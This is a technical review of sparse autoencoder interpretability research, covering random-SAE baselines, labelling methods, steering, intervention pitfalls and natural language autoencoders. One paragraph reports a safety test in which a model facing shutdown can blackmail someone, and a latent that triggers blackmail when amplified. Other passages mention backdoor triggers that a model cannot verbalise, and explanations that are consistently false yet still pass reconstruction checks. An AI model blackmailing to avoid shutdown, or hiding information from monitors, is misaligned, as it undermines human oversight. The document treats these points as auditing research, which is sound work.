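The interpretability result matters most for whether people can recognise real features, but its meaning depends on which half of the SAE was random. Annotators judge a latent by when it is active, which the encoder controls, and in the soft-frozen version the encoder was free to learn anything. The score of about 0.87 therefore shows that an SAE can have readable latents without finding good directions for its decoder. That is a problem for anyone who treats a readable label as evidence about a latent's direction, but it doesn't show that random patterns of activity are readable.

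The frozen encoder tests that directly, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. That is still a lot, given that nobody chose these latents' triggers and the SAE couldn't improve them. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, about 22,000 would have at least a roughly accurate description. But the language model was fully trained, so a random direction through its activations will overlap a little with many learned features. A latent that is active only at the far end of that direction may pick out whichever feature overlaps most. These latents could therefore be readable because of Gemma's training rather than the SAE's.

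The soft-frozen decoder's directions are also less random than the name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a rotation of 37 degrees. If d is the starting direction and u is any unit vector perpendicular to it, the direction can move to

0.8d + 0.6u

Training can set u freely, so the latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature that is perpendicular to d. That is far above the cosine of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations.

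Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 latents has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. So the latents can't match features closely, but a partial match may be enough to score well. They also tried tighter limits on how much training could change the directions. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which reduces the largest possible alignment with a perpendicular feature to 0.31, reconstruction fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and editing only from 0.73 to 0.68. Since training could change the directions much less and the editing score hardly fell, that score can't depend much on having the right directions. They report no interpretability scores for the tighter limits.

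### Known features that the SAE did not find

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 present at a time, so that they would know the true features. They tested four SAE designs under favorable conditions, including 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with it.

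In the more realistic version, the frequency of features ranged from about 6% of samples to about one sample in 300,000. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of them, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 features out of 3,200 and still reproduced about 67% of the variance.

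The frequencies explain much of the first result. Korznikov and colleagues spread them evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances. An SAE that gets only those right is already most of the way to 71%. The equal-frequency result needs another explanation, because no features there are more common than others. With 3,200 directions crowded into 100 dimensions, many combinations of 20 produce nearly the same vector, and most SAEs found a wrong one. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK leaves less room for alternative solutions because it allows exactly 20 active latents on every sample, while BatchTopK enforces its limit only on average across a batch.

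TopK's success didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the fully trained one. The synthetic features were also independent of each other, unlike those of real text, and they had no meaning, so nobody could have tested whether they were readable. The synthetic experiment shows that good reconstruction is compatible with missing almost every true feature, but it doesn't directly test whether a readable latent corresponds to a true feature.

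### Comparisons with human judges

Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models that write and check descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues did read some latents from their frozen SAEs themselves, and found themes such as deadlines and future events, measurements, and words for kindness. But they looked at the best-scoring latents and knew these came from frozen SAEs. They also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, an image network, by looking at pictures that activated each latent to different degrees. In two of the four layers, some trained latents seemed clearer. In the other two, many were ambiguous, and the difference from the random SAEs was not always sharp.

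Labels that people attach to the data in advance may be better at detecting when nothing was learned. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scores an SAE for an image network by how well its latents match concepts annotated in the images. The score dropped sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations. This test covers only concepts that someone thought to annotate, and it doesn't involve anyone interpreting an unfamiliar latent.

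The most recent blind human rating of latents from a random language model dates from 2023. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer model, trained an SAE on the shuffled model, and compared Adam Jermyn's ratings with automated ones. Jermyn rated the trained network's latents higher, but the automated score had a higher median for the shuffled network. Heap and colleagues cite this study as one in which automated scores effectively distinguished random from trained networks. That description fits the latents that respond to more than one token, but not the overall median.

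The shuffled network's latents fell into two groups. Many responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", even when barely active, which made them very easy to predict. The others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could make little sense of them. Among latents that responded to more than one token, the trained network's had better automated scores.

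This is the best evidence that people can tell learned features from unlearned ones, but it comes from one annotator and a very small model, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment on a larger one. Part of the difference came from points in Jermyn's rubric that didn't depend on reading examples. These were given for whether a latent's effects on the next token agreed with its interpretation, and in the shuffled network those effects were meaningless. A perfect single-token latent from that network would lose the 3 points for its effects but keep the other 11, which is still above the threshold of 8 for a quite interpretable latent.

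## Whether a readable label says what a feature does

The single-token latents in the shuffled network were easy to read but had no sensible effects. This is possible because the SAE's encoder determines when a latent is active, while later layers can respond only to the vector that the decoder adds. Labels written from examples describe when the latent is active. To learn what the model does with the latent, annotators would also have to look at the decoder's vector.

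### What activates a latent and what it adds

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured both sides from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. For each latent and each token t in the vocabulary, they computed two scores:

input score = r · pₜ

output score = d · qₜ

Here r is the latent's row of the encoder and d is its direction, normalised as the model would. The vector pₜ represents token t when t appears in the text, and qₜ is the vector the model uses to score t as the next token. A high input score means that t tends to activate the latent, and a high output score means that the latent makes t more likely to come next. A latent passed on the input or output side if its ten highest-scoring tokens on that side were similar in spelling and in embedding, and if a few tokens dominated its scores there.

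In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the first layers passed on the output side, but more than half did in the last layer. On the input side, pass rates were very high in the first layers, and almost no latents passed after the first third of the network. So a latent in an early layer may detect a cluster of related words, while one in a late layer may predict such a cluster, and a label such as "words for cold" doesn't distinguish the two. In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for p and q, the two sides gave similar results. About a quarter of its latents passed on the output side, although that share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection.

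They then checked whether the output scores predicted real effects. In each of several layers, they took 100 latents that had passed, set each to zero on the text that activated it most, and measured how much the score of its top token changed. For comparison, they removed a latent that had no coherent set of tokens but was active at the same position with a vector of the same length. The latent that had passed had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Its median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents. A change of 0.8 shifts the token's odds relative to an unaffected token by a factor of about 2.2.

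This is good evidence that the direct effect of these latents survives the rest of the network, but it covers only latents whose effects could already be clearly predicted from the weights. Most latents in Gemma failed that criterion. Some of them may affect attention, changing which earlier tokens supply information to the current one. A latent can do that precisely and consistently without resembling any input or output word, in which case neither an input label nor a list of output tokens would describe what it does.

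### Two latents for "green"

Even a label that fits both a feature's inputs and its outputs can be too coarse. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates what the MLP layers compute. Both were active on the same token of the question "What is the color of grass?", which a model answered in one word. Both also responded to the word "green" and to similar passages of computer code, and raised the scores of green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other did not change it.

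The two latents had different effects because they influenced different later latents. The researchers traced these influences with virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one unit on another and are calculated by multiplying the weight matrices between them. They also accounted for how often the two units were active together. The latent that changed the answer was strongly connected to latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other was connected to latents for hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colours. To test whether this second latent concerned green as a code, the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing the latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

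To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that one. With n candidates, the normalised rank of the correct latent is

(rank − 1) / (n − 1)

which is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for guesses.

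| Information about each latent | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Its strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Examples and the later latents it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the examples alone, Opus did little better than guessing, but the researchers had picked latents whose examples looked alike, so this result isn't a fair estimate of how often examples mislead. The improvement from adding later connections is more informative, but it is based on ten groups. If each group had four candidates and each ranking amounted to one random guess, the average would have a standard error of about 0.12. The best result differs from 0.5 by only slightly more than that. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and the hex-code prediction is more convincing than the averages.

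The same problem came up in a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally identifies the scenario as a test and refuses. Several latents had examples about desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it, and only that one made the model blackmail when strengthened. An auditor who chose a "desperation" latent by its examples could easily have monitored one that represents only the discussion of desperation.

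### Descriptions written from effects

If input labels leave out a latent's effects, researchers can write descriptions from those effects instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues credit Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) with distinguishing input-oriented descriptions, which predict what activates a latent, from output-oriented ones, which predict what it contributes to the text the model generates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method uses what this report calls the output score. It lists the tokens that a latent's direction promotes most and gives them to a language model to use in writing the description. This takes little compute because it doesn't require searching a large body of text. But it covers only the direct effect on the next token, and the two latents for green look the same by that measure.

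Paulo and colleagues judged effects by what the model writes. They thought this would be easier for some latents, such as the one that produces words to do with reputation. To describe it from its inputs, an annotator would have to work out every kind of context in which the model expects such a word, whereas the pattern in the output is simple. They call their measure intervention scoring. The model continues a prompt once as usual and once while the experimenter intervenes on the latent. A second language model, the scorer, then estimates how probable the description of the effect is, given each continuation. The score is the average over many prompts of

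ln p(description | changed text) − ln p(description | ordinary text)

If the scorer gives the description a probability of 1 in 10,000 after the ordinary text and 1 in 1,000 after the changed text, that prompt contributes ln 10, or about 2.3, to the score. A description that fits any text equally well scores zero.

A strong enough intervention on almost any direction can make a model repeat a single word, and that effect is trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore say that scores are comparable only between interventions of the same strength. They measure strength by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's ordinary next-token probabilities pₜ and the changed ones p′ₜ:

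Σₜ pₜ ln(pₜ / p′ₜ)

If a model gives two tokens a 50% probability each and the intervention shifts those probabilities to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change.

In an experiment on latents from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, each latent had two descriptions, one written from the inputs that activate it and scored by fuzzing, the other written from its effects and scored by intervention. The effect descriptions scored higher than descriptions assigned to the latents at random, and the latents of a trained SAE scored higher than those of an SAE with random weights. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, and many latents with poor fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe. A test that uses only activating examples will therefore reject some latents with clear effects. Because the two scores rate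 different descriptions, the correlation doesn't show that input labels predict effects badly.

### Whether readable dictionaries steer better

Researchers steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations to change what it writes, so they have a practical reason to care about the feature's effects. If readable latents were also the effective ones, someone choosing an SAE for steering could take the most readable. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs, using five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). Each SAE had about 16,000 latents, of which roughly 50 to 820 were active on a typical token.

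For each SAE, a language model described 1,000 latents and tested the descriptions by detection. The share of correct answers is the interpretability score. Wang and colleagues then steered with 100 of those latents, picked at random. They replaced the activation x with

x + αmv

where v is the latent's direction, m its usual scale, such as its largest activation, and α an adjustable strength. The model answered ten instructions. Five served to choose the best of six strengths, and the other five supplied the score. A language-model judge rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it expressed the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F), and the three ratings were combined as a harmonic mean:

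3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a latent that makes the model write only about cake, but in broken sentences, scores zero even if cake is the intended topic.

They compared the two scores with Kendall's rank coefficient, τ, which uses only the order of the SAEs. Take every possible pair. A pair agrees if the more readable SAE also steers better, and disagrees if it steers worse. Without ties,

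τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Suppose four SAEs rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on readability and 2, 1, 4, 3 on steering. Four of the six pairs agree and two disagree, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The 90 real SAEs make 4,005 pairs, and τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means the more readable SAE also ranked higher on steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

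Part of this association may come from sparsity, if sparser SAEs tend to be both more readable and better for steering. Comparing only SAEs of similar sparsity gives these results, with 15 SAEs in each row.

| Latents active per token, approximately | τ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

The average association is 0.17, and its confidence interval includes zero. Only in the sparsest group is the association clearly distinguishable from chance. Preferring the more readable of two very sparse SAEs for steering is reasonable, but there is little basis for doing so with dense ones.

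On the other hand, noise in the scores probably makes the association look weaker than it is. The average steering scores for the three models were between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. The lowest nonzero score an answer can get is 1, so at most 17% of answers scored above zero, and the ranking of the SAEs depends on that minority. Language models also produced both scores, and the steering judge looked for the concept that another language model had named, so a latent with a clear effect but the wrong name fails. The steering score therefore combines how well the name fits the effect with how strong and how harmless the effect is.

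### The latents that steer best

Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with little effect were obscuring the relationship, so they tried to pick out the effective ones. They amplified each latent and measured the change in the average of −ln p over the model's k most likely next tokens. A large change in either direction means the latent strongly influences the next token. For each SAE, they ranked the latents by the size of the change, tried several subsets and kept the one that steered best.

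| Model | All 100 latents | Selected latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.289 |

Keeping the best subset guarantees some of this improvement, but the scores at least doubled. An earlier method, which also selects latents by their effect on the output, reached 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255. The new measure ignores what a latent means. For steering a model, a rough measurement of a latent's effect seems more useful than a good description of what activates it.

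After the selection, the association with interpretability fell to −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that readability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively. Their calculation doesn't establish this, because it compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score of the selected latents. If a readable SAE improves from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less readable one from 0.10 to 0.25, the readable one steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 150%. The interpretability scores are also for whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the selected latents were more or less readable than the rest. Settling the question would require scoring each selected latent for both interpretability and steering.

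### How much steering proves

It is debatable how much a successful intervention proves, so even a perfect association between readability and steering would not show that readable latents are real. The partly random SAEs of the previous section edited facts on Gemma about as well as fully trained ones. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt. If a direction stands for one concept, adding more of it should produce more of that concept. Hewitt trained a single vector that, at four different strengths, steered a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

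An experimenter who tested the first vector at only one strength could have confidently chosen a label and found good evidence for it, even though the label would be wrong at another strength. One objection is that Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave strangely, while an SAE learns its directions from the model's ordinary activations. Hewitt answers that nobody has a defensible definition of a natural direction, and that vectors trained for steering work better than SAE latents. But working better doesn't prove that a vector is natural, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. The experiments show that there are directions whose meaning changes with strength, but not how often an SAE finds one. Testing latents at several strengths would help answer that.

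In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested ordinary SAE latents by trying to reproduce Anthropic's best-known results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. Basic extraction and steering worked, but steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and latents with similar themes were difficult to tell apart. They argue that researchers rely heavily on steering to confirm automated labels because nobody can check millions of them by hand, so if steering is fragile, no reliable check is left.

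The title of Ronge and colleagues' paper gives a simple example of a label that fails, a "coffee" latent that activates on coffins. The latent may be responding partly to spelling, since the two words share their first four letters. If so, it should also activate on "coffer" but not on "espresso", which would be easy to test. As a working standard, Ronge and colleagues accept that a latent represents a concept only if it reliably activates on that concept *and* changing it changes the concept's role in the output. Activity on coffins therefore counts against the "coffee" label, even if strengthening the latent makes the model write about coffee. Someone could still use the latent for steering, but using it to detect coffee would produce false positives on text about coffins.

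Their standard is stricter than a test of examples, and it may be too strict. The reputation latent that Paulo and colleagues found would fail it because the latent has a clear effect but no simple trigger. Reporting a latent's trigger and effect separately is better than demanding that one concept cover both. The replication is also limited as a criticism of Anthropic because its model and SAEs differ from those in the original work on Claude 3 Sonnet, and some of the fragility may be specific to the replication's SAEs.

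### Changing one thing at a time

When an experimenter edits a latent, the way the edit is made can produce an effect of its own. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Write h for the activation, z for the list of latent strengths, D for the decoder matrix and b for the decoder's offset. The reconstruction error is

e = h − (b + Dz)

To change a latent, an experimenter replaces z with an edited list z′. The careless method is to pass b + Dz′ on to the next layer, which changes the latent but also discards e. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend putting the error back:

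h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The offset and the error cancel, so the activation changes only by the difference between the two decoded lists.

Suppose the activation is (4, 3, 2), b is zero, and an SAE has two latents with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both at strength 3. The reconstruction is (3, 3, 0) and the error is (1, 0, 2). Suppose also that the model's output is the sum of the activation's three numbers, and that the experimenter wants to know the effect of switching off the second latent.

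| What the next layer receives | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The original activation | (4, 3, 2) | 9 |
| The reconstruction, with no edit | (3, 3, 0) | 6 |
| The reconstruction, with the latent off | (3, 0, 0) | 3 |
| The original activation, with the latent off and the error kept | (4, 0, 2) | 6 |

The latent contributes 3 to the output, but the careless method produces a fall of 6, which would make the latent look twice as important as it is. The second row shows how to catch the mistake, since the output falls by 3 even when nobody edits anything. Subtracting that 3 would correct the result in this example. In a real network the later layers are nonlinear, so the damage from the missing error and the effect of the edit don't add up, and it is safer to keep the error.

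Even when the error is kept, the edited activation may be unnatural. Ronge and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Anthropic researchers set a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its largest observed value. Before the edit, Claude said that the best way to get to the grocery store down the street was to walk. Afterwards, it suggested walking across the bridge. The effect fits the label, but that value never occurs in ordinary use, and such a large activation may trigger behaviour that has little to do with the latent's normal role. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest using replacement values that occur naturally, comparing the edit with others of the same size, and measuring effects on things that the edit was not supposed to change.

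### Routes the model does not normally use

A clean edit with a natural value can still mislead. In the earlier three-number example, copying one input's value along a diagonal direction changed the output through a number that was zero on both inputs. Lamsiyah and colleagues take the general pattern from Makelov and colleagues (2024). In this pattern, the direction mixes two parts, *a* and *s*. Part *a* varies with the concept but has no connection to the output. Part *s* can change the output but is normally dormant, meaning it doesn't vary between the inputs.

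If a and s are perpendicular and of length 1, the mixed direction is v = (a + s)/√2. Suppose two inputs differ by Δ along a and not at all along s. Their difference along v is Δ/√2. Copying it from one input to the other therefore adds

(Δ/√2)v = (Δ/2)a + (Δ/2)s

The first term has no effect on the output. The second moves the dormant part by Δ/2, which changes the output. The edit has therefore turned a difference that didn't affect the output into one that does.

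Testing the two parts separately reveals the problem. Copying the difference along a alone does nothing because a is disconnected, and copying it along s alone does nothing because the two inputs are the same there. If only the mixture has an effect, the model's normal computation doesn't use the mixture. This test requires knowing how to split the direction, which can be difficult. When the next step is a single matrix multiplication, anyone with the weights can compute the disconnected part, which consists of the changes that the matrix turns into zero. But an activation that feeds many later layers rarely has a part that none of them use.

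Removing a latent can also mislead in the other direction, by making a latent the model uses look unimportant. Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever the evidence for it adds up to at least 1, and two separate paths each supply 1. Without one path, the total is still 1 and the answer doesn't change. An experimenter who removes the paths one at a time will therefore see no effect, although the model uses both and fails without them. Removing both together would reveal this, but an SAE with 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs, so the experimenter needs some independent reason to suspect a particular pair. A shared label could supply that reason, so readable labels could help in designing the experiment, though they can't replace it.

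### What neurons add to the output

Neurons avoid one of these difficulties, reconstruction error, because the vector that a neuron adds is part of the model itself. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, published a study of what neurons contribute to a model's output. They interpreted the neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

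The automated description of their "John" neuron doesn't mention the name, although the neuron adds it in two unrelated facts. Listing the tokens that the neuron's output vector promotes could also give a wrong description. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the model always receives the *opposite* of that vector.

The sign also matters for Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative would never count toward this figure, because it can't be both positive and negative on the same token. But the finding does mean that a neuron nearly always contributes a single concept to a particular answer.

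They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. This seems to conflict with Ronge and colleagues' finding, in a model of the same family, that steering depends on the choice of layer. Both findings can hold if a vector means much the same thing throughout the network but has a much stronger effect in some layers than in others.

Facts turned out to be spread across neurons, much as the two paths to "Paris" would suggest. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Switching them off one at a time would have made most of them look unnecessary.

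In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap used such descriptions, covering both inputs and outputs, to choose neurons for steering models. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained steering methods. As detectors of harmful text, the chosen neurons generally beat keyword search but did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results are some of the best evidence that readable descriptions can predict effects, at least when they cover the output as well as the input. But Shone and Dunlap selected the neurons most likely to work, and a search through many thousands of neurons can succeed even if the typical description is poor.

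## How much of a feature can be put into words

A description may poorly predict when a unit activates because the annotator wrote it carelessly, or because no text of that length could do better. Most descriptions are a phrase or a single sentence. Whether a longer description would help depends on why the pattern is hard to describe.

People can often recognise a pattern that they can't state. Most people know a friend's handwriting on sight but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. The intruder task can reveal latents that track such patterns, because annotators only have to point to the passage that doesn't belong. These latents are intelligible, but they will score poorly on any test that relies on a written description.

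Existing words may be accurate but too coarse. If a latent responds only to plural nouns in algebra, the label "plural nouns" fits every example but leaves out the restriction to algebra. A longer description would help, and a new word might too. People may be unable to understand some other patterns, however many examples and pages of explanation they get, perhaps because the unit depends on thousands of small regularities at once.

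A low score alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities. A researcher has to change the test, for example by giving people examples instead of a description, or by allowing a longer description.

### Replacing activations with predictions

A very strict test of a description is to replace the unit's real activations with ones predicted from the description. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained a transcoder to predict the output of that layer's MLP from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active on each token, and a language model wrote a one-sentence description of each latent.

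Paulo and Belrose then replaced the transcoder's encoder with another language model, Llama 3 8B. For each latent, Llama read the description and a passage, and predicted how strongly the latent should be active on the last token. They kept the 32 highest predictions, passed them through the transcoder's decoder and put the result back into Pythia. This took 327 million predictions for 10,000 passages.

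Llama's raw ratings were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose matched them by rank to each latent's real activations. For example, a rating higher than 99.9% of Llama's ratings for a latent was replaced by the activation higher than 99.9% of that latent's real activations. Most predictions became zero because latents are inactive on most tokens.

The transcoder alone raised Pythia's loss to about that of an early version trained on 25% of the data. When every latent was predicted from its description, the loss matched that of a version trained on 10% to 15%. Setting the layer's output to zero raised the loss about as much. When Paulo and Belrose replaced a random subset of latents instead of those with the best detection scores, the predictions raised the loss more than zeros did. An SAE trained on the same layer gave similar results.

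Simple arithmetic explains most of the failure. Specificity, the share of inactive latents that Llama correctly labels inactive, averaged around 80%. Suppose Llama also identifies all 32 active latents.

| Specificity | Latents wrongly judged active on each token | Share of "active" judgements that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

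The usual detection test makes false positives look less serious than they are because about half of its passages activate the latent. A scorer that recognises all of those and wrongly accepts 20% of the rest still gets 90% of its answers right. Across a whole layer, that 20% false positive rate would switch on thousands of latents that should be off.

This experiment tested one-sentence descriptions read by a fairly weak model, so it doesn't set a limit on what language can express. Some of the damage also came from the rank matching. When Paulo and Belrose matched Llama's ratings to the distribution of real activations on the test passages themselves, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer set to zero, so the descriptions contained some useful information. Paulo and Belrose suggest making the descriptions more specific by contrasting each latent with very similar ones.

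### One label for many latents

Human labels can also fail to distinguish one feature from another. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann analysed 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier study. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. They labelled 101 latents "plural nouns".

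McCann measured the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking out one latent from 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. If *n* latents share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ *n* bits to identify the right one. That is 0 bits for a unique label and 6.7 for "plural nouns". The average over all the latents is 2.85 bits, about the same uncertainty as a choice among seven latents.

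The latents that share a label are distinct but often related. Those labelled "plural nouns" come from 18 different sites in two models. A model that tracks whether a noun is plural may need a latent for this in several layers, and then the same label is correct for each. McCann accepts that some collisions may be harmless for this reason. The 82% figure is also a poor estimate for a whole dictionary, because nearly all of the most common labels in this collection concern a few points of grammar, such as singular and plural.

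Still, the experts' notes record differences that their labels omit. Some of the "plural nouns" latents are active in algebra or scientific writing, some are active in several languages, and some predict "are" or "were". The experts wrote notes for 70 latents, and 39 of those notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". The labels average three words, so in many of these cases ordinary language was adequate, but the annotators wrote too little.

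One of McCann's remedies is to divide a description's detection score by the number of latents that share the description, which would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009. This penalty is easy to evade, since changing one latent's label to "nouns in the plural" would restore its full score without adding information.

McCann's other proposal is better. It compares two similar latents, using passages that activate only the first and passages that activate only the second. A judge reads the first latent's description and rates how likely each passage is to activate that latent. If the description fits both latents equally well, the judge will rate the right passage higher only half the time. McCann gives the procedure but didn't run it. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise reserve their strongest grade of evidence for descriptions that distinguish a feature from similar ones and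 pass tests on near misses. Neither test can separate two latents that are always active together and differ only in their effects.

### Descriptions from experiments

Annotators can also improve a description by experimenting on the unit. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before describing them. A judge model that read the descriptions could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict strong activations token by token. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones, they repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that the best possible replacement of this kind could repair. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 100 units and the best possible replacement would lower it by 80, the predicted activations lower it by about 58.

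These results don't necessarily contradict the failure on Pythia, because the tests were very different. Paulo and Belrose used one-sentence descriptions and replaced up to 32,768 latents at once, while Tigges and colleagues used far more thorough descriptions and focused on strong activations of individual neurons. Small errors that hardly matter in one neuron could still ruin a layer's output if every neuron had them.

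The 95% figure can also overstate how good a description is. Suppose a neuron is active in 1% of passages and the judge makes errors on 5% of both kinds of passage. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Random text also seldom includes near misses. One of the neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for "tornado". A description that mentioned only Colorado would score very well on random text while missing that second mode.

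The agents might also find good descriptions for directions that have no special role in the model. The analysis of what neurons do in circuits includes baselines with random directions for this reason, and the same comparison matters for the descriptions. In Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-encoder SAE, where the latents respond to random directions, about 30% of them scored above 0.7 on a similar test. The 95% is evidence that neurons are special units only if random directions score clearly lower when equally diligent agents describe them.

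### Turning whole activations into text

A label has to fit every token on which a unit is active. An alternative is to write a new text for every activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic with a pair of language models. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers record an activation h on one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
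2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which h replaces the embedding of one token. It writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads z without seeing h or the original passage, and produces an estimate ĥ. This copy has only the layers up to the one that h came from.
4. The error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns to reduce it by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that lead to smaller errors.

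An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. For a warm start, the researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions.

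The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the typical distance between an activation and its reconstruction is about 55% (√0.3) of the typical distance between an activation and the average.

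Some of the remaining 30% is probably information that the verbaliser hadn't yet learned to describe, since the score rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Some may be noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider the possibility that some information can't be verbalised at all. For example, a model with a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. Variance also doesn't measure importance, since a small part of an activation can determine what the model writes. And because the text describes an activation as a whole, a good reconstruction doesn't show that any single latent or neuron has an adequate description.

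### Why readable text need not be true

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can't directly check whether a text describes an activation accurately, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Instead, they use a second model to test whether the activation can be rebuilt from the text. But a false text can work just as well as an accurate one if it is false in a consistent way.

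Suppose the verbaliser would normally write z, and the reconstructor R turns it into R(z). Now let the verbaliser swap subjects according to a fixed scheme π, writing about dogs whenever the passage is about baking, and about baking whenever it is about dogs. The reconstructor can learn to undo the swap before doing what it did before:

R(π⁻¹(π(z))) = R(z)

The reconstruction is identical, so the error can't be used to detect that every text is now false. Training favours ordinary, accurate English only because it begins with a warm start and penalises drifting too far from that starting point. In some early runs without a warm start, the texts became gibberish while the reconstruction improved.

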